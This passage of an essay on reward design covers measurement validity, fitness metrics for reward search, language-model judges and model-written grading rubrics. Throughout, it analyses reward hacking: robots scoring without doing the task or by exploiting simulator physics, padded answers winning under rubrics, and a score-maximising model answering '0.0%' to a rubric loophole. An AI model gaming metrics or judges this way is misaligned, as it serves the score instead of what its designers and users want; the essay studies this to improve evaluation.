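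In 1938 Bridgman conceded that his statement equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a symposium in 1953 he admitted that he had never worked out what makes an operation suitable, and complained that he had created a Frankenstein. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hasok Chang doubts that Bridgman ever meant to offer a general theory of meaning. Even in 1927, Bridgman had argued that the stress inside a solid body is physically real because it shows up in several distinct ways, whereas an electric field shows up only through the force and charge that define it. So he already thought that a concept was better supported by several operations than by one.

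The philosopher Uljana Feest defends a milder version, which she finds in the work of psychologists who took up Bridgman's ideas. Edward Tolman, for example, defined hunger in rats as time since the last feeding. He didn't deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment. On Feest's reading, such definitions specify "partially and temporarily" what a researcher will treat as a sign of the thing under study, and the researcher can replace them later.

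Most fitness metrics seem to be provisional definitions of the task. An engineer writes one line of code to start a search and expects to change it if the results look silly. But a provisional definition can be mistaken, and to recognize that, the engineer needs some idea of the intended task apart from the metric.

### The dilemma for a fitness metric

If the fitness metric $F$ defines the task, nobody can hack $F$, because there is nothing to achieve beyond the score. An agent can still hack the reward it trains on. The boat that circled the green blocks collected plenty of reward but didn't finish the race, so a metric based on finishing would have exposed the failure. But there is nothing to check $F$ itself against. In Eureka's kettle task, the metric gives full marks once the spout is close to the bucket. If that metric defines the task, a robot can complete it by holding a full kettle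 upright beside the bucket, even though no water leaves the kettle.

Now suppose the robot has hacked the metric. Then pouring means more than having the spout in the right place, and the extra meaning must come from something other than $F$. It might come from the wording of the task, a person watching the robot, or another measurement, such as the water level in the bucket. Since the search selects rewards by $F$ alone, this extra meaning doesn't affect which reward is chosen.

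In practice the engineer would patch the metric, perhaps by requiring the water level to rise. But if the metric defines the task, the patch has replaced one task with another, and neither is closer to pouring than the other. To call the new metric an improvement, the engineer has to compare both versions with an idea of pouring that neither defines.

Combining several metrics, as Chen and colleagues did, leaves the same problem. The combined score is still an $F$, so it either defines the task or can fail to match it.

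Most people will accept that a metric can be wrong, but they then need a way to find out how wrong it is without a perfect metric to compare it with.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had this problem, since nobody has a perfect measure of anxiety or intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is still the classic treatment. It defines a construct as an attribute that researchers suppose people have and expect test performance to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a test captures that attribute. Researchers have to consider it whenever no available criterion is good enough to define what they want to measure.

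Their example is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If you only want to predict sweating, that number is all you need. If you say that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat when they fail. You then need more evidence:

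- The test correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers.
- It correlates at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the students' thinking.
- It correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale.
- Patients with anxiety score highest among the diagnosed groups, followed by those with depression, people with no diagnosis, and those with psychopathic personalities.
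- The test has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values.

The last result makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The others are what a theory of anxiety predicts. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations. Researchers now use "convergent evidence" for a correlation that the theory predicts, and "discriminant evidence" for the absence of a correlation that the theory rules out. No single correlation proves much, but each one removes some rival interpretations.

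The method has become more important because language models can produce measures so easily. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, point out that an economist can ask a model for many plausible definitions of a concept such as policy uncertainty, each with slightly different boundaries. The model can also help test them against related quantities. But they argue that it can't determine which definition answers the research question, because that takes theory and knowledge of the subject.

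Some psychologists think correlation is the wrong way to judge whether a test is valid. Borsboom observes that almost everything correlates with everything else to some extent, so if correlation were enough, every test would measure everything. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A mercury thermometer is valid because changes in temperature make the mercury expand and contract. On this view, researchers should validate a test by studying how the attribute affects the score.

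*Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2020) argues that a test's validity depends partly on what researchers want the measurement for, because no single standard for how much of the variation in scores the attribute must cause works for every purpose. If all changes in the attribute must affect the score and nothing else may, even the best intelligence test fails, because motivation and mood also affect the results. If some effect is enough, a test of anything that intelligence influences, however distantly, counts as a test of intelligence.

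Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, keep the causal definition but ask for a relationship "of sufficient strength". They also distinguish the validity a procedure is capable of from the validity of particular scores. This distinction fits reward hacking fairly well. Distance gained may be a decent measure of running for most policies, but it doesn't measure how well a policy runs if that policy has found a loophole.

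### Does forward speed measure running well?

Suppose the designer of a humanoid wants it to run well, meaning that it covers ground quickly on alternating feet, keeps its balance and would work on a real floor. The metric is forward speed. To test the metric, the designer trains a few hundred policies on a wide variety of rewards, so that some fall, shuffle or hop and others have good gaits, and then checks how speed correlates with other measurements.

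| Other measurement | Expected if speed measures running well | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the gait, from clips adjusted so that every robot moves at the same pace | Positive | Near zero or negative |
| Distance covered after a sideways push | Positive | Near zero or negative |
| Time with hands, knees or trunk on the ground | Negative | Near zero or positive |
| Depth to which the feet sink through the simulated floor | Near zero | Positive |

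The first three rows test for convergent evidence. The last tests for discriminant evidence, because feet can sink into a solid floor only through an error in the simulated physics, which has nothing to do with running well. Cronbach and Meehl show how to quantify the irrelevant variance in a test. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, a correlation of 0.40 between a creativity test and arithmetic knowledge means that at least $0.40^2$, or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. By the same reasoning, if speed correlated at 0.50 with sinking feet, at least a quarter of the reliable variance in speed would have nothing to do with running well.

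High correlations can mislead too. Imagine that half the policies fall over immediately and get 0 for both speed and gait. The other half stay upright, and for each measure their scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Within this half, speed and gait are completely unrelated. Over all the policies, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\tfrac14 \cdot 5^2}{\tfrac14 \cdot 5^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1^2} = \frac{6.25}{6.75} \approx 0.93.$$

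The high correlations between speed and gait quality arise only because robots that fall over do badly on both. Among the half that stay upright, speed is uncorrelated with gait quality, and the search picks its winner from that half. The designer should therefore recalculate the correlations using only the fastest policies.

Even that may not be enough, because the search keeps producing policies that nobody has tested. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves their schoolwork, the test may well be a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure. Training a robot on rewards selected by $F$ is a form of coaching for $F$. The designer can check the other measurements as the search continues. If speed keeps rising while recovery from pushes and gait ratings stay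 flat, the robot is probably not running better. The high-scoring but unnatural humanoids in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* may be an example of this.

However, disagreement with human raters doesn't necessarily mean the metric is wrong. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first gained acceptance because it tended to agree with teachers' judgments of their pupils. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would trust an IQ score of 135 over three teachers who complained that the child was stupid, and would look for another explanation for the complaints. A robot's joints and weight differ from a person's, so its best way of running may look odd to human raters. If the odd gait also copes well with pushes and rough ground, the raters are more likely to be wrong than the metric.

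The causal account is useful when a score is surprising, because it leads us to ask what produced the speed. If the robot becomes slow when its feet are prevented from sinking, the physics error was responsible. But the account also requires running well to be a real attribute that causes speed, which is doubtful. Speed is part of what the designer means by running well, along with balance and the use of the feet. These may just be things that somebody wants, with no single property of the robot that causes them all.

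### The case for a fixed metric

An operationalist can reply that all this depends on people agreeing about the construct. Cronbach and Meehl concede this. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Nobody has a developed theory of what it means for a humanoid robot to run well, so two engineers could argue about a gait indefinitely, and either could dismiss an unwelcome result by saying that the gait isn't *really* running.

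A fixed, public metric settles such arguments because anyone can recompute it, and researchers can't change the standard after seeing whose method won. Without shared metrics, nobody could compare Eureka with the systems that came after it. But Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, argue that making a proxy more legible can make it less faithful to what it stands for. This may apply to distance gained per step, which is about as legible as a metric can be.

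The operationalist can also say that a strict definition stops people from stretching concepts too far. Bridgman held that a concept has no meaning where nobody can carry out its operation, and he complained that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff". Programs have no such cutoff either, so code that calculates distance gained will return a number for a robot sliding along on its back. Perhaps the designers had only upright gaits in mind when they adopted the metric. If so, it defines running only for upright gaits. The sliding robot is then outside the metric's domain, and anyone who reports its score as a running score is misusing the metric.

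This answers the dilemma well because it lets $F$ define the task without counting every hack as a success. But someone has to decide where the domain ends. A rule that the trunk must stay above a certain height would exclude the sliding robot, but the search might then find a strange upright gait that nobody had thought of. The designers would have to decide whether that gait was inside the domain, and $F$ gives them no basis for deciding.

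The English potter Josiah Wedgwood faced a practical version of this problem in the 18th century. His kilns were so hot that mercury vaporised and glass melted, so no existing thermometer worked in them. He noticed that pieces of clay shrank in great heat, and he built a temperature scale on the assumption that they shrank in proportion to the temperature. Its zero was red heat, which is above the boiling point of mercury, so the clay and mercury scales did not overlap. This would have been acceptable under Bridgman's principles, because the new operation defined a new concept that was not presented as an extension of the old one.

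But Wedgwood and others wanted to know what his numbers meant in ordinary degrees. He linked the clay scale to the mercury scale using the expansion of silver, which overlapped with the bottom of the first and the top of the second. The conversion put his air furnace at 21,877°F, about twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

The chemist John Frederic Daniell later used workshop experience to argue that such figures couldn't be right. On Wedgwood's scale, silver melted at four and a half times the temperature of a full red heat. Every chemist who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, without the fuel or draught that such a temperature would need. The scale also put iron's melting point more than 5,000 degrees above the heat at which smiths weld it, although iron already begins to melt when it is welded.

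Daniell was clearly right that Wedgwood's clay scale was wrong, and he relied on facts that connect a kiln with everyday heat, such as that more fuel makes things hotter. If shrinking clay had defined temperature in the kiln, he would have had nothing to object to, and a strict operationalist has to say that he was talking about something else. Hasok Chang concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a concept's meaning can rest on operations that aren't measurements, like melting a crucible. Part of operationalism still holds, because Wedgwood needed a fixed procedure to have any scale to argue about, and it took more operations to correct that scale. The clay scale was a provisional tool of the kind Feest describes, and an early step in what Chang calls epistemic iteration, in which each measure starts from an earlier one and corrects it.

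Some fitness metrics can be corrected in the same way. The water level in the bucket can correct a metric for the kettle task, as the silver crucible corrected Wedgwood's scale, and no one needs a theory of pouring to read it. A metric for running well is harder to correct. Melting silver and burning fuel could correct the clay scale because both depend on temperature, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Tal doubts that questionnaires about well-being can improve as thermometers did, partly because ethical considerations also bear on what they should measure. A similar difficulty arises when a metric has to capture what a designer wants. No further measurement could show whether the lower collision rate of Zhao and colleagues' robot makes up for its cutting people off more often, because that depends on how much the designers mind each problem.

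## People and language models as evaluators

Most people could watch two robots move through a crowd and say which one they prefer, and a search can use these judgments as its fitness score. Nobody then has to write down what makes walking or driving good, as long as a person can recognize it.

### Preferences as fitness scores

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) built *REvolve*, a reward search based on human verdicts. They see a chicken-and-egg problem in Eureka's need for a metric $F$, since anyone who can write a good metric could arguably write a good reward just as easily. That overstates the problem a bit, because a metric only has to identify success, while a reward also has to guide a learner towards it. But for a task like driving, even the metric is hard to write.

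Their three tasks are driving a car through a simulated neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand. A generation of the search has six steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from a description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables.
2. The learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. People watch clips of two policies, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what was satisfactory and what needs improvement.
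4. A formula turns these choices into a rating for each policy, which becomes the fitness of its reward function.
5. A new reward function joins the pool if its rating is at least the average of its subgroup. There are 13 subgroups, which preserve some variety.
6. GPT-4 writes the next 16 reward functions from those in the pool, with higher-rated ones more likely to serve as parents. About half the time it changes one component of a single parent, and otherwise it combines components from two. The prompt includes the ticked boxes, turned into sentences.

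The rating formula is the Elo system from chess. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, then A's expected score against B, and its new rating after the comparison, are

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}, \qquad \sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + 32\,(f - E_A),$$

where $f$ is 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. When two policies rated 1500 meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A policy rated 1600 gains only 8 points for beating one rated 1400, but drops 24 if it loses.

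Hazra and colleagues prefer pairwise comparisons over marks out of ten because raters would have to keep adjusting their marks as the policies improved. They also pair policies from different generations, which puts old and new policies on one scale. Ten people each judged 20 pairs per generation, or 1,400 comparisons over seven generations.

A new group of raters then compared the best policies from each method. The table gives the policies' Elo ratings. "Metric" means that a hand-written fitness function and automatic training statistics replaced the human feedback.

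| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

By the Elo formula, REvolve's driving policy should beat the expert's in about 74% of comparisons and the version that used a metric instead of human feedback in about 57%. The second gap is small, at about 50 Elo points. A policy can gain roughly that much by winning seven of ten comparisons against equally good policies, which happens by luck about one time in six. Still, human feedback did better than the metric on all three tasks with both search methods, which is hard to attribute to luck.

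The reason for the gain is less clear, because the human version changes both the fitness score and the text that GPT-4 receives, which now describes the behaviour itself instead of the values of reward components. Either change could account for the gain. The human version also scores better on the hand-written metrics, even though the metric version was selecting on those same metrics. Human judgements and metrics therefore seem to largely agree on these tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody can write a metric.

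A further test shows a flaw in the driving metric. Hazra and colleagues trained new policies on REvolve's best driving reward in a different simulated area with heavier traffic. The policies lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps and scored 0.68 on the metric, while a human driver completed all 1,000 and scored 0.75. The metric is mostly an average of how well the car keeps to its target speed and its route, so a short drive can score nearly as well as a complete one.

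Raters could miss the same problem. At the target speed, a clip covers about 300 to 400 metres. A car that crashes every few kilometres will look fine in most clips.

### The slower humanoid

Ma and colleagues also tested human feedback on Eureka's running humanoid, for which $F$ is the distance gained at each step. GPT-4 wrote only one reward function per round. A person then explained in everyday language what the robot should do differently, and this text replaced the automatic summary of training. Ma and colleagues wanted a natural gait, which they considered difficult to express as a metric.

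They then showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of a robot trained on the best reward from the original search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human feedback, even though it ran a bit slower. Its gait also looked safer and more stable to the researchers, which was the aim of the feedback.

The slower robot scores lower on $F$, but most of the students preferred it. Their judgment was a fairly independent check, since any mistakes they made are unlikely to come from the formula for distance gained. If their preference reflects what the designers wanted, the original search had found a robot with a higher score but a lower value $U$ than the slower one.

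But the instruction was to run "as fast as possible", and the slower robot is also worse by that standard. $F$ captured the instruction reasonably well, but the instruction left out that people also want a running robot to look stable.

This comparison covered only one pair of robots, and a preference between two videos doesn't show the reason for it. A student might have chosen the slower robot because it seemed less likely to fall, or only because it moved more like a person, in which case the faster gait might still be better for a robot's body. A preference also doesn't show whether either robot is good enough to use. Elo ratings have the same limit, since a policy can reach 1600 by beating bad ones. Some failures, like the 3-kilonewton press on a patient's arm, don't appear on video at all.

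Combining several people's preferences can also hide their disagreement. Suppose one rater ranks three cars A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single ranking fits all three majorities, but the Elo formula still gives each car a rating near 1500. Three raters who think the cars are equally good could produce the same ratings.

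### Judges that miss what changed

People are slow and expensive evaluators. Each generation of REvolve took one to two days to train, after which ten people watched more clips, and a new task means starting again. A language model can give a judgment at any time for very little money. It typically receives a prompt with a criterion and the material to judge, which may be text, still frames or video, and returns a score or a choice between two candidates. The search then uses the answer as it would a person's.

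Whether these verdicts have construct validity is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from judges of text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, start from the observation that most research on judges tests whether irrelevant changes affect their verdicts. A judge that approves everything passes that test perfectly. They therefore measure two quantities for each judge $J$, using edits $T$ to a text $x$:

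$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \text{ for edits that should not matter,}$$
$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \text{ for edits that should.}$$

$S$ is invariance and $R$ is sensitivity. A good judge needs both to be high, and neither constrains the other. For example, a judge that approves everything has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$.

The criterion in their experiment is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a method may improve predictions in one river basin. Changing "one river basin" to "all river basins" widens the claim's scope, and changing "may improve" to "substantially improves" increases its strength. Models from one family wrote the edits and models from a second family checked them. Three people who did not know which sentence had been edited then decided whether it claimed more than the evidence allowed. Seven judges from other model families graded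 the sentences on a scale. The researchers turned the grades into verdicts using a separate cut-off for each judge, chosen so that $S$ was at least 0.90.

On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. The judges almost always ignored the edits they should have ignored, but they missed about two thirds of the edits that mattered.

| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Scope | 44.5% |
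| Extension to another domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Should not matter | 8.4% |
| Change of register | Should not matter | 5.3% |
| Change of format | Should not matter | 2.9% |

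All seven judges were better at catching changes of scope (average sensitivity 0.383) than changes of strength (0.262). The best judge overall, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.561, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, reached 0.093. These are mostly small, cheap models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. If a judge lowers its grade slightly without crossing the cut-off, that counts as a miss. This is appropriate for a search that uses only the verdict, because two candidates with the same verdict have the same fitness.

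Low sensitivity matters more in a search than in a one-off evaluation because, after a few rounds, the candidates tend to differ in small ways. If one of those differences doesn't affect the verdict, the search won't favor the better version, and will instead select whichever candidate has a side effect that raises the verdict.

Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with a public set of labels, so Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested the labels. They trained simple predictors to guess which of two answers was labelled better, using surface features such as length, punctuation and short runs of characters. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

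| Label set | Where the labels come from | Surface predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How each pair was built | 54.7% |

The paper gives this range, 55% to 67%, for five label sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and so has no figure for pairs.

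RewardBench limited the length of preferred answers to remove the advantage of long ones, but this reversed the bias, and picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. Choosing by length comes closest to chance on RM-Bench because it includes every answer in three styles and compares answers across them.

A surface feature can be a legitimate clue to quality. For example, a longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more. The MT-Bench result therefore doesn't mean that the voters cared only about length, and Chen, Chen and colleagues say they can't tell how much it mattered. But a judge that agrees with 70% of the MT-Bench votes does hardly better than a program that can't understand the answers, so that level of agreement is weak evidence that the judge evaluates content.

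### What the judge has to see

A judge can also fail because it lacks the relevant facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

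To measure the effect, Kumar and colleagues ran each judge with and without the source material and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. One test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The score was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but price made little difference to the scores in either condition.

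If an answer would be right given one document and wrong given another, a judge that has neither document must return the same verdict in both cases. The judge's general knowledge sometimes makes up for the missing document, but not reliably.

An uninformed judge can be worse than no judge. In another experiment, a model revised its own answers using a judge's feedback, much as happens in a reward search. The answers had to meet constraints that a program could check, such as a required format, and initially met 84% of them. Feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions lowered this to 70%, whereas simply asking the model to revise raised it to 87%. Withholding all the instructions is an extreme case, but a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did almost as much damage.

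The kind of evidence the judge receives also matters. For news summaries, a judge with the original article had a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a good summary written by a person lowered this to 0.618, because the judge began to flag correct sentences that the human summary left out. But for questions with one correct answer, the judge scored 0.919 with the answer, 0.852 with background material and 0.645 with neither. Running is more like summarising, because a robot can run well in many ways. A judge that compares every gait with one good example might mark down gaits that are just as good.

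Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues recorded in advance failed, so their measurements are better supported than the theory of regulation they used to make the predictions. The main comparison is simple enough that it doesn't depend on the theory.

### Judging research proposals

Sometimes no document settles the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

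Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. After it, agreement was 68% among preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%. They calculated the 77% using scores from researchers who had been in the other discussion, so it doesn't just reflect participants in the same discussion persuading each other. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement on those pairs was 83%.

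Of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, agreeing with the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. This is weak evidence of skill, because random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they are among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which model is best.

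These labels are opinions, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which project was more useful. A model with better judgment than the experts would sometimes disagree with them. But if the experts' preferences correlate with quality, such a model should still agree with them much more often than it would by chance.

One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 reasoned in very little text and couldn't search the web. More time might well improve both scores. The models did better when the two proposals answered different questions, and Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 such pairs. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one addresses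 it.

### Is a model that judges a model circular?

A language model's verdict on a language model's work adds nothing when both make the same mistake. If GPT-4 mistakes another gait for a trot, it will write a reward for that gait and then approve the result. Some people object that this makes the method circular by construction, but two models can share some mistakes without sharing all of them.

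A judge catches fewer flaws when it shares the reward designer's misconceptions. Suppose one reward in five produces a flawed gait, and the judge passes every sound gait but misses 30% of the flawed ones. Then 7% of the gaits that pass are flawed, down from 20% without the judge. If half of the flaws come from a misconception the judge shares, and it always misses those, the figure is 14%. It stays at 20% only if the judge shares every misconception. The check is still useful when half of the flaws come from a shared misconception, but repeating it would remove more of only the other flaws.

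Defenders of model judges can also reply that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. Half the participants in Booth and colleagues' observation study failed to write a reward that encoded a simple task, but almost anyone can see that a robot is dragging its hind legs. A model that writes poor rewards might therefore still be a decent judge of the behavior they produce.

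TASTE suggests that this advantage doesn't extend to every task. Claude Opus 4.6 could write plausible research proposals, but newer models could barely tell which ones the experts would prefer. Writing a plausible proposal is probably easier than working out whether it is a good idea. Optimisation also reduces the advantage. Unlike checking an answer by multiplication, judging a gait can be led astray by appearances, and a search through hundreds of rewards will tend to select gaits that look better to the judge than they are.

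The other reply is that a judge can have evidence that the producer lacked. The experiments with source documents support this only indirectly, because the system that answered the question about the house already had the passages and misread them. Reward design is a better example. GPT-4 writes a reward function before any robot has trained on it, while the judge sees a recording of the trained robot. The designer could also give the judge force readings, or runs in which someone pushes the robot. A mistake in the reward code affects those measurements only through the robot's behaviour, which is what the judge is meant to check.

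The objection is stronger when researchers validate the judge itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues had people decide which edits made a scientific claim too strong, because if a language model had decided, any blind spot common to all the models would have counted as correct. Kumar and colleagues scored the revised answers with a program, because a second judge with the same errors as the first could have scored those errors as improvements.

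An evaluator also needs a standard to judge by, and better evidence doesn't provide one. If a model judge had been given Eureka's instruction and the two videos of the running humanoid, it could have seen how both robots moved, which the model that wrote the rewards could not. But the instruction was to run as fast as possible, and a judge that applied it literally would have picked the faster robot, which most of the students rejected.

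## Grading rubrics written by language models

A rubric is an attempt to write down the standard for a good answer as a list of criteria that a judge can check one at a time. Researchers use rubrics mostly to train language models on questions without a single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice, where no program can calculate a score. Each question gets its own rubric, usually written by another language model, so this is a form of automated reward design that uses criteria in English instead of code.

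Rubric generation lacks one step of the Eureka loop. Eureka trained a policy on each candidate reward and kept the one whose policy scored best on $F$, which is impractical for rubrics because there are so many of them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a science collection of 29,418 questions with about 27 criteria each, or nearly 800,000 criteria in total. So most generated rubrics are used in training before anyone has seen what a model learns from them.

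### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a rubric has $K$ criteria. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the judge sets $s_k$ to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}.$$

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They set the weights by hand, at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

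Yang, Guo and colleagues used a collection that includes a medical question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The question's rubric has sixteen criteria. The table shows shortened versions of four, with illustrative weights on Gunjal and colleagues' scale, and two invented answers. In the short answer, the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 and becomes rare after 5. The padded answer includes the same main range among several paragraphs about anatomy and treatment, along with the false claim that most children need surgery.

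| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the wider range, from about 6 months to 5 or 6 years | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves out unrelated treatment and diagnosis | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 1.3 / 2.7 = **0.48** | 2.4 / 2.7 = **0.89** |

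A worried parent would be better off with the short answer. Every mark in the table is correct, so a better judge would not change the result. The short answer would win only if the last criterion had a weight above 1.4, which is more than the weight on the essential fact. Adding a pitfall criterion against medical errors, with a weight of 0.9, narrows the gap, but the padded answer still wins by 0.67 to 0.61.

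Most of these studies train with an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, so a padded answer only has to score higher than the others in its group for the model to learn to pad.

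Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better than fixed weights, but the judge then weights the criteria itself, and nobody can inspect those weights.

### Where the criteria come from

The simplest way to get a rubric is to give a model the question and ask for one. The standard then comes from the model's own knowledge and priorities. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asks for a definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with a criterion that gave full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no prevention trials. A second model, instructed to score as highly as possible, answered 0.0% and got 100 points, while an honest answer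 explaining why the evidence gave no figure got 36.

Eleven language models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions, and between 8% and 26% of the rubrics gave an unsupported answer at least as many points as the honest one. On a harder set of 45 questions, the researchers asked three of the models to make sure the rubric rewarded faithful handling of the evidence, but unsupported answers still scored at least as well as honest ones on 22% to 49% of the questions. None did so under rubrics based on the researchers' certificates, which list what the evidence does and doesn't allow an answer to claim.

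A reference answer gives the rubric writer more information. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical questions using three kinds of rubric, then tested them on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Models trained with rubrics generated from reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics generated without them and 34.8% for rubrics written by people. A simpler method, in which the judge compares each answer with the reference and gives a mark out of ten, scored 31.7%, almost the same as rubrics generated without a reference. When a rubric is generated from a reference answer, the standard comes from whoever wrote that answer, which in this research may be an expert or a stronger language model.

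Another approach derives criteria by comparing a better answer with a worse one. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), people's preferences determine which answer is better, and a model writes criteria that distinguish the two. *OpenRubrics* keeps the rubric only if a judge using it picks the answer people preferred. *CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar filter and calls the preference label "ground truth". With one pair per question, this filter is weak. A rubric that favoured one answer at random would pass half the time, and one that rewarded length would pass whenever people preferred the longer answer.

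*QUBRIC* (2026) replaces human preferences with a rule that an answer from a stronger teacher model is better than one from the model in training. The prompt for the rubric writer also describes content found in both answers as probably essential, so a mistake that both models make could become a critical criterion. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares rubrics on pairs of synthetic answers, with another language model as the comparator. It notes as a limitation that the comparator may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code.

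All these rubrics stay fixed once training begins. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) instead add criteria during training by comparing the current model's answers with those of a reference model. This can catch flaws that appear only during training, and it improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. But the comparison shows only how the answers differ, and someone or something still has to judge which differences are improvements. Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that updating the rubrics together with the model being trained can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift.

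### Hacking the judge and hacking the rubric

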